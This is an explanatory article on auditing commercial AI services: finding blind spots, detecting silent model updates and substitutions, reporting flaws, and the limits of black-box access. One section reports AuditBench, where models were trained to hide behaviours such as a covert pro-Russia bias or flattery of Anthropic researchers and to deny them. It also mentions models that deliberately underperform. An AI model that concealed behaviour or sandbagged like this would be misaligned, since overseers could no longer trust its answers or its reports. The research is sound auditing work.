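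If review catches every error, the customer saves $600 by spending $60. Reviewers will miss some errors, but here they need to catch only one in ten for review to pay for itself. The rule doesn't have to be precise either. If it wrongly flagged another 70 requests, review would cost $200, still well below the $600 saved.

At $2 per review and $50 per error, even a review that catches every error saves money only where the error rate is above 4% ($2 ÷ $50). If the model is wrong on 3% of the other 970 requests, reviewing them all would cost $1,940 and save about $1,455.

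It is harder to predict whether sending the slice to another provider's model will help, because models from different companies often make the same errors. The customer already has 100 labelled requests from the slice and can run the second model on them before switching.

### Changing the prompt

With a language model, the customer can also add a few worked examples to the prompt, or an instruction such as "Reviews that praise one part of a product may still be unfavourable overall". Google Cloud advises customers to try this before any further training. It is quick, but the customer has to test the new prompt on labelled requests that were not used to write it.

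Dey and colleagues developed a test for deciding whether to adopt a corrected confidence score, and the same arithmetic works for prompts. The customer runs the old and new prompts on the same requests, starting with an imaginary stake of 1. They multiply the stake by 1.5 for each request that the new prompt corrects and halve it for each one that it newly gets wrong. Requests with the same result under both prompts leave the stake unchanged. If the new prompt is no better than the old one, the stake will not grow on average, and the chance that it finishes at 20 or more is at most 5%. Eight corrections are enough to reach 20 if there are no new errors, but ten are needed if there is one.

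A customer who tries five prompts has five chances of a lucky result, so the target rises from 20 to 100, which takes 12 corrections without a new error to reach. Dey and colleagues blend several multipliers instead of using one. In their experiments with confidence scores, this approach adopted a better score in 43% of trials, compared with 15% for an older method.

A new prompt can also cause errors outside the slice. If it removed all 12 errors in the slice but caused 12 new ones among the other 970 requests, the total number of errors would stay the same, and the rise of 1.2 percentage points in the error rate outside the slice would be hard to detect. The customer can avoid this by using the new prompt only for requests that the rule places in the slice.

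### Further training by the provider

Some providers offer fine-tuning, in which they train a copy of the model further on the customer's examples. The customer still can't see the weights, but the new model may handle the slice better. OpenAI's guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, recommends starting with about 50 good examples and holding others back to compare the new model with the original.

This option is becoming scarcer. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access to fine-tuning in May 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists models from Amazon and Meta, but only one from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku from 2024. Google Cloud still offers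 several kinds of fine-tuning for its Gemini models and suggests at least 100 examples for the standard kind.

The choice of training examples matters. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) compared two ways of using known errors. The simpler method adds each error to the training data with its correct label. In the other, a person or a language model (GPT-3.5) suggests why the error happened and what related errors might exist, then writes new labelled examples of the original error and the related ones. Each method added examples equal to about 2% of the original training data.

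The researchers retrained two models, BERT and the small version of Llama 2, on three tasks: judging film reviews, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Relabelling the known errors cut confident errors by about 10%. Adding new examples cut them by about 19% (22% when GPT-3.5 wrote the examples and 16% when people did), and overall accuracy stayed within about one point of the original. Using GPT-3.5 cost $46, compared with $1,072 for the 168 people.

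Examples written by people cut BERT's confident errors by 56% in one test on sentence meaning but raised them by 5% in one on questions and answers, where several participants had misunderstood the task. On average, most of the confident errors remained, so a customer who fine-tunes a model should measure the slice again before ending any review. The evidence is indirect for users of cloud services, because Lippmann and colleagues trained the models themselves and counted errors on texts that a program had altered to provoke mistakes, not on ordinary traffic.

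### Reporting the flaw

Only the provider can correct the model for everyone, but it may not have a channel for this kind of report. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) notes that developers who pay for reports of flaws often accept only security problems. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second programme for safety and abuse, which covers problems such as attacks that trick an agent into leaking a user's data. It does not list ordinary wrong answers, although OpenAI may reward reports of other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. A report that the model mislabels a shop's reviews would probably not qualify. Responses can be slow even for security flaws, and *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) cites a case in which major providers took a long time to respond to a report about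 language software.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers didn't know the systems existed, and the forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (for example, through the API or another company's product) and the user's location, which can affect which laws apply. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. A customer should therefore supply all these details, along with a description of the slice, its measured error rate and some examples the provider can rerun.

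Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models may have the same flaw. They built a free tool, also called FLARE-AI, that turns one form into a standard report and can send it to several developers and flaw databases at once. The tool is still at the demonstration stage and delivers reports to only a few organisations, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Until a provider fixes the flaw and a new sample from the slice confirms the fix, the customer has to keep its own safeguards.

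## Noticing when the provider changes the model

Those safeguards fit the model that was audited. If the provider later retrains or replaces it, the customer may keep paying people to review a slice that the new model handles well, while its errors on other inputs go unchecked. The customer needs a way to notice the change, preferably one cheap enough to run every day.

### Two years of commercial services

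For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) collected 1,761,417 predictions from the commercial services of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others between 2020 and 2022. They sent the same inputs each time, so any difference came from the service. Performance shifted in more than 60% of the 63 pairs of service and dataset. The table gives the accuracy for some pairs.

| Service and dataset | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
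|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, spoken digits (DIGIT) | 82.7% | 81.1% | 78.3% |
| IBM, spoken digits (DIGIT) | 74.7% | 78.0% | 74.1% |
| Google, spoken digits (DIGIT) | 30.1% | 54.3% | 52.8% |
| IBM, spoken digits (AMNIST) | 98.3% | 91.2% | 98.5% |
| Amazon, opinions in text (YELP) | 86.9% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Baidu, opinions in text (SHOP) | 92.2% | 92.2% | 92.2% |

A customer who tested IBM's service on AMNIST in 2020 and again in 2022 would have missed a seven-point drop in between. Some services hardly changed, and Baidu's text service gave identical answers in all three years. By contrast, the image-tagging service EPixel changed more than 70% of its answers on one collection of photographs. Its accuracy fell by over 20 points, putting it behind Google's service, which it had outperformed in 2020.

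Confidence scores also changed, and not always in the same direction as accuracy. Between 2020 and 2021, Microsoft's speech service became slightly less accurate on DIGIT, while its average confidence rose by almost 32 percentage points on the recordings that it labelled the same way both times. If a customer sent every label with a confidence below a threshold τ of 0.65 to a reviewer, a wrong label with a confidence of 0.50 would have been reviewed in 2020. A year later, the same wrong label might have had a confidence of 0.82 and been accepted without review, which would have changed it from a known unknown to an unknown unknown.

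The change in accuracy also understates how much a service has changed. If an update fixes 30 answers in every 1,000 and breaks 25 others, accuracy rises by only half a percentage point, although 55 answers are different. If the 25 broken answers all fall among 30 inputs that share a description, the customer has a new blind spot with an error rate of at least 83%. IBM's service gained 3.3 points on DIGIT between 2020 and 2021, or about 66 of the 2,000 recordings, yet 20.6% of its answers changed, or about 412. As many as 173 of those could have gone from right to wrong. A customer can find these changes only by storing every answer from the audit and comparing old and new answers input by input.

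### Names that point to a different model

Customers can avoid some model changes. A program that uses a general name, such as Google's "gemini-flash-latest", will switch models whenever Google changes the model behind that name. A dated or numbered name is safer, but only until the provider retires the model. Mistral withdrew its Magistral models from its API in 2026 and, according to UK AISI's documentation, now redirects requests for them to Mistral Medium 3.5 or Mistral Small 4. Magistral always reasoned before answering, but its replacements do so only if the customer turns reasoning on. A program written for Magistral may therefore keep running without an error message, but with reasoning turned off.

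A provider can also change how a setting works without renaming the model. When a customer requests low reasoning effort from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the service currently applies high effort, and DeepSeek has indicated that a future update will change this. Customers can avoid some surprises by setting every option explicitly, since defaults can differ between versions. For example, Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort, and Opus 5.5 defaults to medium.

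### Changes that the provider did not intend

The companies' own accounts of several incidents in 2025 show that a version name guarantees little about how a model will behave. Three of the incidents involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, and all three were caused by the standing instructions given to the model.

In February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. On 14 May, somebody made another unauthorised change, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI promised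 to start publishing its prompts so that the public could review every change.

According to xAI's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update on 7 July accidentally restored old instructions to its chatbot Grok, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible for the behavior. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes one of those lines, in which Grok was told that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". He looked for that text in the prompt history that xAI had published and could not find it. A provider's record of its own changes is worth reading, but a customer can't assume that it is complete.

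Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs from the same summer. The first, which began on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a compiler, a program that translates code for the hardware, and could make the model drop the most probable next token. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

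Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month. It declared the incident resolved on 17 September on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025). Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The problem would also have been hard for a customer to detect by testing. If a customer had run 500 test questions a day in early August, about four a day would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if two of those answers had been wrong as a result, measured accuracy would have fallen by only 0.4 points.

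Once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some users had persistent problems while others had none. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so customers have to monitor the platform they use.

### Remeasuring a classifier with fewer queries

The most direct check is to repeat the original test. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) introduces MASA, a method that does this with fewer queries for services that return labels. It estimates changes in the confusion matrix, a table that gives the share of inputs for every combination of correct and predicted label. When the accuracy of IBM's service fell on AMNIST in 2021, the matrix showed that a major cause was that the service labelled recordings of "four" as "five".

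The customer needs a labelled test set and the old confusion matrix. The method then works as follows:

1. Divide the test set into groups by correct label and difficulty. A cheap open model's confidence is good enough as a measure of difficulty.
2. Query the service on two inputs from each group.
3. Give each group the score (p/n)(σ + ⁴√(a/n)), where p is the group's share of the test set, n is the number of queries spent on it, σ measures how much the service's answers vary within it, and a sets the weight given to exploration. Query one random input from the group with the highest score.
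4. Update n and σ and repeat step 3 until the budget runs out.
5. Combine the groups' results in proportion to their sizes and subtract the old matrix.

For step 3, σ² is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the predicted labels. If the service gives every input in a group the same label, σ is 0, and a few queries are enough to establish this. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the service splits its answers 90 to 10 in the first and 50 to 50 in the second. Then σ is 0.42 for the first group and 0.71 for the second, so the best way to divide 1,000 queries is about 375 to the first and 625 to the second.

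Chen and colleagues tested MASA on the 12 service-dataset pairs, out of 36, whose accuracy had changed by more than one point in a year. MASA needed 51–94% fewer queries than random sampling to estimate the change within a fixed small error. The largest saving was for Google's speech service on AMNIST, with about 1,100 queries instead of 18,500. At Google's price of $60 per 10,000 queries, that is $6.60 instead of $111. On Amazon's text service, 2,000 queries were enough to show that an apparent two-point improvement on YELP combined a gain of 2.7 points from negative reviews with a loss of 0.6 from positive ones.

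However, comparing confusion matrices reveals only net changes. If an update corrects the classification of 25 negative reviews and misclassifies 25 others that were previously right, every entry in the matrix stays the same. MASA is also too expensive for a daily check on a reasoning model. At 6 cents a call, the price in the earlier examples, the 1,100 to 10,300 queries it needed would cost $66 to $618.

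### Alarms that read a single token

A daily alarm only has to detect that the model's outputs have changed, not measure its accuracy, so the questions can be meaningless. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the logprobs of the most likely tokens. Almost any change to the model's weights changes these logprobs slightly.

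The numbers also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because the provider processes each request together with other customers' requests and may use different machines. The method therefore compares averages:

1. Collect several replies from an earlier period and the same number from a later one.
2. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest logprob in that reply instead.
3. Average each token's logprob over each period, take the difference between the two averages without its sign, and average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result S.
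4. Shuffle all the replies, split them at random into two groups of the original size, and recalculate S. Do this many times.
5. If very few shuffles give an S at least as large as the real one, the p-value is small and the model has probably changed.

Suppose one token's average logprob goes from −0.10 in the earlier period to −0.16 in the later one, and another's goes from −2.40 to −2.10. The absolute differences are 0.06 and 0.30, so their mean, S, is 0.18. If three of 1,000 shuffles give an S of at least 0.18, the p-value is 0.003.

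To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models, for example by training them on a few extra conversations or deleting some of their weights. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked a changed model above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. Logprob tracking scored 0.915, repeating 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and comparing the full answers to 25 prompts scored 0.670. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly queries cost $0.14 a year for logprob tracking, $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the full answers.

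Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 replies with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable because anyone can keep a copy of the weights.

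Nobody confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably harmless, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed. That suggests a superficial change to how the software splits text into tokens. A test that can detect a single step of extra training will also flag changes that make no difference to a customer's product.

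The main obstacle is access to logprobs. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI also began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter. That would raise the yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still low.

### Questions on which the model is undecided

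*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect model changes without logprobs. At a temperature of 0, a model should always choose its most probable token, so the same input normally produces the same reply. But on a few inputs, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the reply varies between requests.

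A tie is useful because a tiny change to the model breaks it. A model gives every token a score, and the odds between two tokens are e^(d/T), where d is the difference between their scores and T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens are tied and an update moves their scores apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of queries to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the other token almost never appears.

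Their method, B3IT, has a setup stage and a daily check:

1. Send the model many one-token inputs, three times each, at a temperature of 0. Keep five that produce more than one reply.
2. Send each of the five another 50 times and record how often each reply appears.
3. At each later check, send each of them three times.
4. For each input, add up the absolute differences between the old and new shares of every reply and divide by two. Average the results over the five inputs.

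If an input originally produced "the" half the time and "a" half the time, and all three new replies are "the", the distance is 0.5. That could easily be chance, since three replies from an unchanged model would all be the same word a quarter of the time. But the chance of this happening on all five inputs is only about 0.1%. In live monitoring, the researchers also waited until the average distance had stayed above 0.5 for at least four days.

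In tests on altered open models, B3IT scored 0.9 on the same scale as before, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method scored 0.88 and cost $67. Of 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints, 73% had at least one border input among the first 1,000 inputs tried.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the provider had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with about twice as many parameters. A changelog entry may explain two more, but the researchers had no such confirmation for the other five.

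B3IT can also work on reasoning models if the API returns the reasoning, because the first word of the reasoning can serve as the reply. It failed on two endpoints that hid the reasoning. A border input is specific to one model, so the customer has to find new ones after a real change. Finding them usually costs less than a cent.

### Comparing ordinary answers

On models that withhold logprobs, temperature and reasoning, only the text of the answers remains. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system called Stability Monitor that repeats a fixed set of prompts, 800 short requests in all, every few hours. It converts the answers into embeddings and calculates an energy distance for each prompt,

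E = 2 × (average distance between old and new answers) − (average distance among old answers) − (average distance among new answers).

If the average distance is 0.50 between the two sets and 0.40 within each, E is 0.20. If the model hasn't changed, answers from different days differ about as much as answers from the same day, and E is close to 0. The system adds up the distances for all the prompts and computes a p-value by shuffling, as in logprob tracking.

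Frequent tests produce false alarms, as do long lists of suspected blind spots. Thirty independent daily tests at the 5% level would have a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm if the model never changed. Stability Monitor therefore accumulates evidence over time, much like the imaginary stake used earlier to compare prompts. It reports a change when the total passes a fixed limit, then uses the latest answers as its new baseline.

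In controlled tests, the system detected a switch to a different model, a new version, different serving software or a compressed copy of the same model at the next check. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues compared providers of the open model Kimi K2. The version hosted by Moonshot, the model's developer, never triggered an alarm, while the one at DeepInfra triggered an alarm at nearly every check. In December another provider, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a move to different hardware after a machine failed, though the alarm did not show whether the answers had become worse.

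Each check takes 800 requests, so the method is cheap only if each request is cheap. If each request to a reasoning model cost 6 cents, one check would cost $48.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, deliberately ignores small changes. It tests whether resellers of language models supply the model they advertise or secretly substitute a cheaper one. An honest reseller may add its own instructions or use another temperature, so the test should not flag those changes. It relies on questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and any one model answers inconsistently about very obscure ones. For some questions in between, a model consistently gives an answer, often a wrong one, that other models don't give.

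The auditor first has the official model propose obscure numerical facts, asks about each one several times with different prompts and settings, and keeps the questions whose answers never change. The auditor can also drop questions that a cheap model answers identically. Next, the auditor asks the official model the remaining questions again and calculates a 99% upper limit on how often it contradicts its earlier answers. Finally, the auditor puts the questions to the reseller and counts the mismatches. If the limit is 5% and there are 200 questions, an honest reseller should average at most about ten mismatches. The auditor flags the endpoint if there are sixteen or more, which would happen by chance only 4.4% of the time.

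Among 16 commercial models, the test detected all 155 substitutions that would have made financial sense, with no false alarms. It also raised no false alarms in 30 trials in which the researchers varied the instructions, temperature and supporting documents, while four other methods raised between 6 and 29. If a reseller substitutes a budget model for only some requests, two rounds of questions detect this 95% of the time once the substitution affects 15–34% of requests, depending on the models.

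Fang and colleagues then checked 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms and flagged seven, six of which were advertised as Claude models. In one case, 47.9% of the answers from a supposed Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the official ones, compared with 4.3% when the official model repeated the test. Two of the other flags were borderline. The researchers treat a flag as a reason to investigate, because it shows only that the answers are inconsistent with the official model's.

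A customer who buys directly from the provider can use the same questions to compare the model's current answers with its past ones. This should reveal whether the provider has switched to another model, but it could easily miss a new filter or revised standing instructions.

### Which alarm works on which model

Changes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are hard to detect because it always reasons, hides the reasoning, and rejects requests for logprobs or a particular temperature. The table compares the methods.

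| Method | What the API must return or accept | Cost | Usable on GPT-6 Astra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASA | Labels | 1,100–10,300 queries per comparison | Yes, for tasks with fixed labels |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | $0.14 a year, hourly | No |
| B3IT | Temperature near 0 and a visible first word | $2.20 a year, hourly | No |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 short requests per check | Probably, but expensive |
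| KBF | Text | $0.67 per check on GPT-6 Astra | Yes |

The answers for MASA and Stability Monitor are inferences from what the methods require, but Fang and colleagues ran KBF on GPT-6 Astra. At $0.67 per check, weekly checks would cost about $35 a year and daily checks about $245, plus the cost of preparing the questions.

Models such as GPT-6 Sol accept both settings when the customer turns reasoning off, so the two cheapest alarms could run in that mode even if the product uses reasoning. This is a reasonable compromise because the two modes probably share the same weights, so a change to the weights would show up in both, although the alarms would miss a change to the reasoning alone.

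### A routine

On the day of the audit, the customer should store every test input with the model's answer, its confidence and the correct label. The customer should also record a baseline for whichever alarm the API allows, so that the alarm can then run daily.

When it goes off, the first tests to rerun are those for known blind spots. In the earlier example, the shop had 100 labelled reviews containing faint praise. Sending them again costs $6 at 6 cents each, and nobody has to check anything new because the correct labels haven't changed. The shop can see at once whether it still needs reviewers for that slice. It should also recalculate how many errors have a confidence above τ, in case the scores have moved. Waiting a few days to see whether the change lasts would avoid some unnecessary work, but an incident like the one at xAI in July 2025 would be over by then.

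The old tests can't reveal a new blind spot, so the customer also needs to run a fresh search. Stored answers make this search much cheaper than the first. Suppose the shop has a pool of 10,000 unlabelled reviews, and the update has again fixed 30 answers in every 1,000 and broken 25. Sending the whole pool again would show 550 changed labels. A person could check those for $55, at 10 cents each, and would find about 250 new errors. Finding the same errors by labelling the whole pool would cost $1,000. The shop could group the new errors by the methods described earlier. Language models give some inputs a different answer on every run, so it helps to know in advance how many labels differ between two runs on the same day.

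The search should sometimes be run even when there has been no alarm. A change that shortens answers may leave the first token the same, and a new filter for one topic would not affect the answer to the prompt "x". Partial faults are also easy to miss. If each query was routed independently, the 15 queries of a B3IT check would have had about an 11% chance of including a misrouted one when Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of requests, and about a 93% chance at 16%.

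Some endpoints will set off the alarm almost every time, as DeepInfra's did. Their customers can look for a steadier host for the same model, or stop using the alarm and rerun the blind-spot tests on a fixed schedule.

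## What queries alone cannot show

The shop may do all of this and find nothing new through its tests or alarms. If the tests used a random sample of its traffic, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate for that kind of traffic and that version of the model. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its chance of finding a blind spot depends on what the blind spot looks like. Researchers disagree about how much more an auditor could learn with fuller access to the model.

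### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access, which help in different ways when looking for blind spots. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as logprobs, to ordinary queries. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and the intermediate values it computes. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and tested the model.

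| Access | What it adds to the search |
|---|---|
| Queries | Errors on the inputs the auditor tries |
| Logprobs | A confidence score without repeated queries, and cheap alarms for changes |
| Weights | The model's own measure of which inputs are similar, and clues to the rule behind an answer |
| Training data | Kinds of input that are missing, rare or wrongly labelled |
| Documents and internal tests | Failures the provider already knows about, and gaps in its testing |

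Logprobs mainly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose a model that answers without reasoning would say "harmless" 70% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly. With logprobs, the auditor can read the 70% from one query. Without logprobs, 100 queries give an estimate with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Training data is a more direct guide to blind spots, because the auditor could see at once that the cat and dog classifier had never been trained on a white dog.

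### The argument for looking inside

Casper and colleagues object to black-box audits mainly because a model has too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and can easily miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. Casper and colleagues add that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a hidden model without further assumptions. Random sampling, for instance, assumes that future traffic will resemble the sample, and even then it can't rule out a rare input with serious consequences.

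An auditor who sends queries tests the whole product, and can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain its answer helps little, because the explanation often doesn't match its reasoning.

Access to a model's internal values could also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only try many conversations and report that the answers didn't differ. With internal access, the auditor could train a classifier to predict from the model's internal values whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed, the model would probably have nothing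 on which to base different answers. However, a capable model's internal values probably do encode the user's politics, and finding this wouldn't show whether the answers change. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an open problem.

### The argument for queries

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the finished model. They argue that only the finished model can show how a system behaves, because the same data or procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. An auditor who noticed that the training data lacked white dogs would still have to test the classifier to learn whether it got them wrong.

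Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access. It exposes fewer trade secrets than access to the weights or the training procedure. The same test works on any model that takes the same kind of input, so a customer can use it to compare providers or repeat it after an update. An auditor can also try situations that haven't yet arisen in use. Cen and Alur compare such testing to crash-testing a car, which doesn't require inspecting every component.

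Documents can reveal a risky decision before it does harm. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts in Facebook's news feed gave a "reaction", such as an angry face, five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts provoking angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company reconsider.

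The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur describe a minimum that they say isn't always enough, and Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more. But the misrouted requests at Anthropic and the resellers' substituted models show that an auditor and a customer can use the same model name and get different behaviour. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they say that the results of a black-box audit are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice.

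### Experiments that vary the auditor's access

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of one open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

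| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and prefilled answers, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and generated user messages, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and changes to internal values meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

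The three best tools gave the agent control over the raw text that the model continued. One of them, generated user messages, had the model write what a user might say next. This exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked there. The agent found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models, while none of the tools that used the model's internals helped.

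Sheshadri and colleagues count all of this as black-box access, but most customers of closed services have less access. Anthropic's newer models reject prefilled answers, and an API that accepts only chat messages doesn't allow raw text completion. The 35.5% for ordinary chat is therefore a better estimate of how well such a customer could do with a similar agent.

The internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The results also depend on the agent's skill. In two-thirds of the investigations where the agent could use raw text completion without a second model's help, it never did, so a better investigator might get more out of either kind of access. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.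 Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

The best evidence for the other side comes from Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They tested small open models on simulated decisions, such as whether a loan applicant was a good or bad credit risk. The usual black-box test changes only the stated gender and compares the answers. For their own test, they set the gender to "unknown" and changed the model's internal values instead:

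h′ = h − (the part of h that lies along the gender direction) + λv.

Here h is the list of values partway through the model, v is a direction that separates feminine from masculine text, and λ runs from −1 to 1. The bias score is the slope of the model's output as λ changes. If the predicted chance of "bad" rose steadily from 35% to 45% over that range, the score would be 5 percentage points per unit of λ.

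For one Llama model, the black-box test found a difference of less than 1 point between men and women, but the internal test gave a score of 5 points against men. The two tests differed more for a model trained on legal texts, which had to decide whether to convict a defendant from a short quotation in either African American or mainstream white English. The black-box test found a difference of 2.9 points, while the internal test found 19.7.

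The larger number may not be the right one. When Cyberey and colleagues calculated the race direction from a different set of texts, the legal model's score fell from 19.7 to 4.6. The black-box results were even less stable, because stating the defendant's race outright changed the difference from 2.9 points against Black defendants to 14.7 points in their favour. Cyberey and colleagues also found that when the inputs contained strong indirect clues to gender, the black-box results moved closer to the internal ones. In that case, an auditor who knew what to try could have used queries to find what access to the weights revealed.

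In the clinical audit by Liu and Yang, the weights added almost nothing to what GPT-6 Astra learned about two small networks from queries alone. The experiments don't show that weights are generally more useful than queries, but they suggest that varied queries matter a great deal and that weights can help an auditor choose them. None of the three studies tested whether training data or the provider's own test results would help more, though a customer looking for blind spots would probably want those most.

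### Why a count of failures is a lower bound

In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of AI tools for lawyers, Williams (2026) argues that failure rates measured from outside a model are lower bounds on the true rates, because some failures are visible only inside the model. This is right about the number of distinct failures. If an auditor has confirmed seven blind spots, the model has at least seven.

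It is less clearly right about rates. The error rate in a random sample can be above or below the true rate by chance, and a search that targets errors usually overstates it. Some hidden flaws also cause no errors on current traffic. A customer who sent the cat and dog classifier only black dogs and white cats would correctly measure an error rate of zero, even though the classifier mislabels white dogs.

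Williams gives a better reason to expect measured error rates to be too low: reviewers miss errors of omission. A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists, but can find out whether a draft has left out an important precedent only by doing the research again. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are wrong and reviewers notice only 40 of those errors. The measured error rate is then 8%, although the true rate is 10%. Reviewers can also mark correct answers as wrong, which raises the measured rate, so it is a lower bound only if someone has checked the reported errors.

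### Searching once instead of a thousand times

Customers of the same model often search for the same blind spots. Williams writes that New York's legal institutions tell courts and legal aid groups to test AI tools for themselves. The resulting tests are small and hard to compare, and each organisation starts "from scratch". One judge improvised reliability experiments while deciding a case.

A provider could prevent much of this repetition by publishing its own test results for each type of input. In the earlier example, a specialist's labels cost $25,000 for a random search but $500 for an auditor who already knew where to look. If 100 clinics used the same model, separate searches would cost them $2.5 million in total, while checking a blind spot the provider had disclosed would cost $50,000. The clinics would still need those checks, because their patients may differ from the people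 in the provider's tests.

Even a limited disclosure could help. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI confirmed to METR, an outside evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A customer could similarly ask for a yes-or-no answer on, for example, whether the provider's tests had found unusually high error rates on Spanish text.

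Providers have good reasons for caution. Logprobs can reveal details of a model's design, such as its size, and information about safeguards can help attackers bypass them. For example, a published list of the phrases that a hate-speech filter misses would help people post hate speech. Charnock and colleagues add that auditors who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another, and that supporting outside tests takes staff time and can delay a release.

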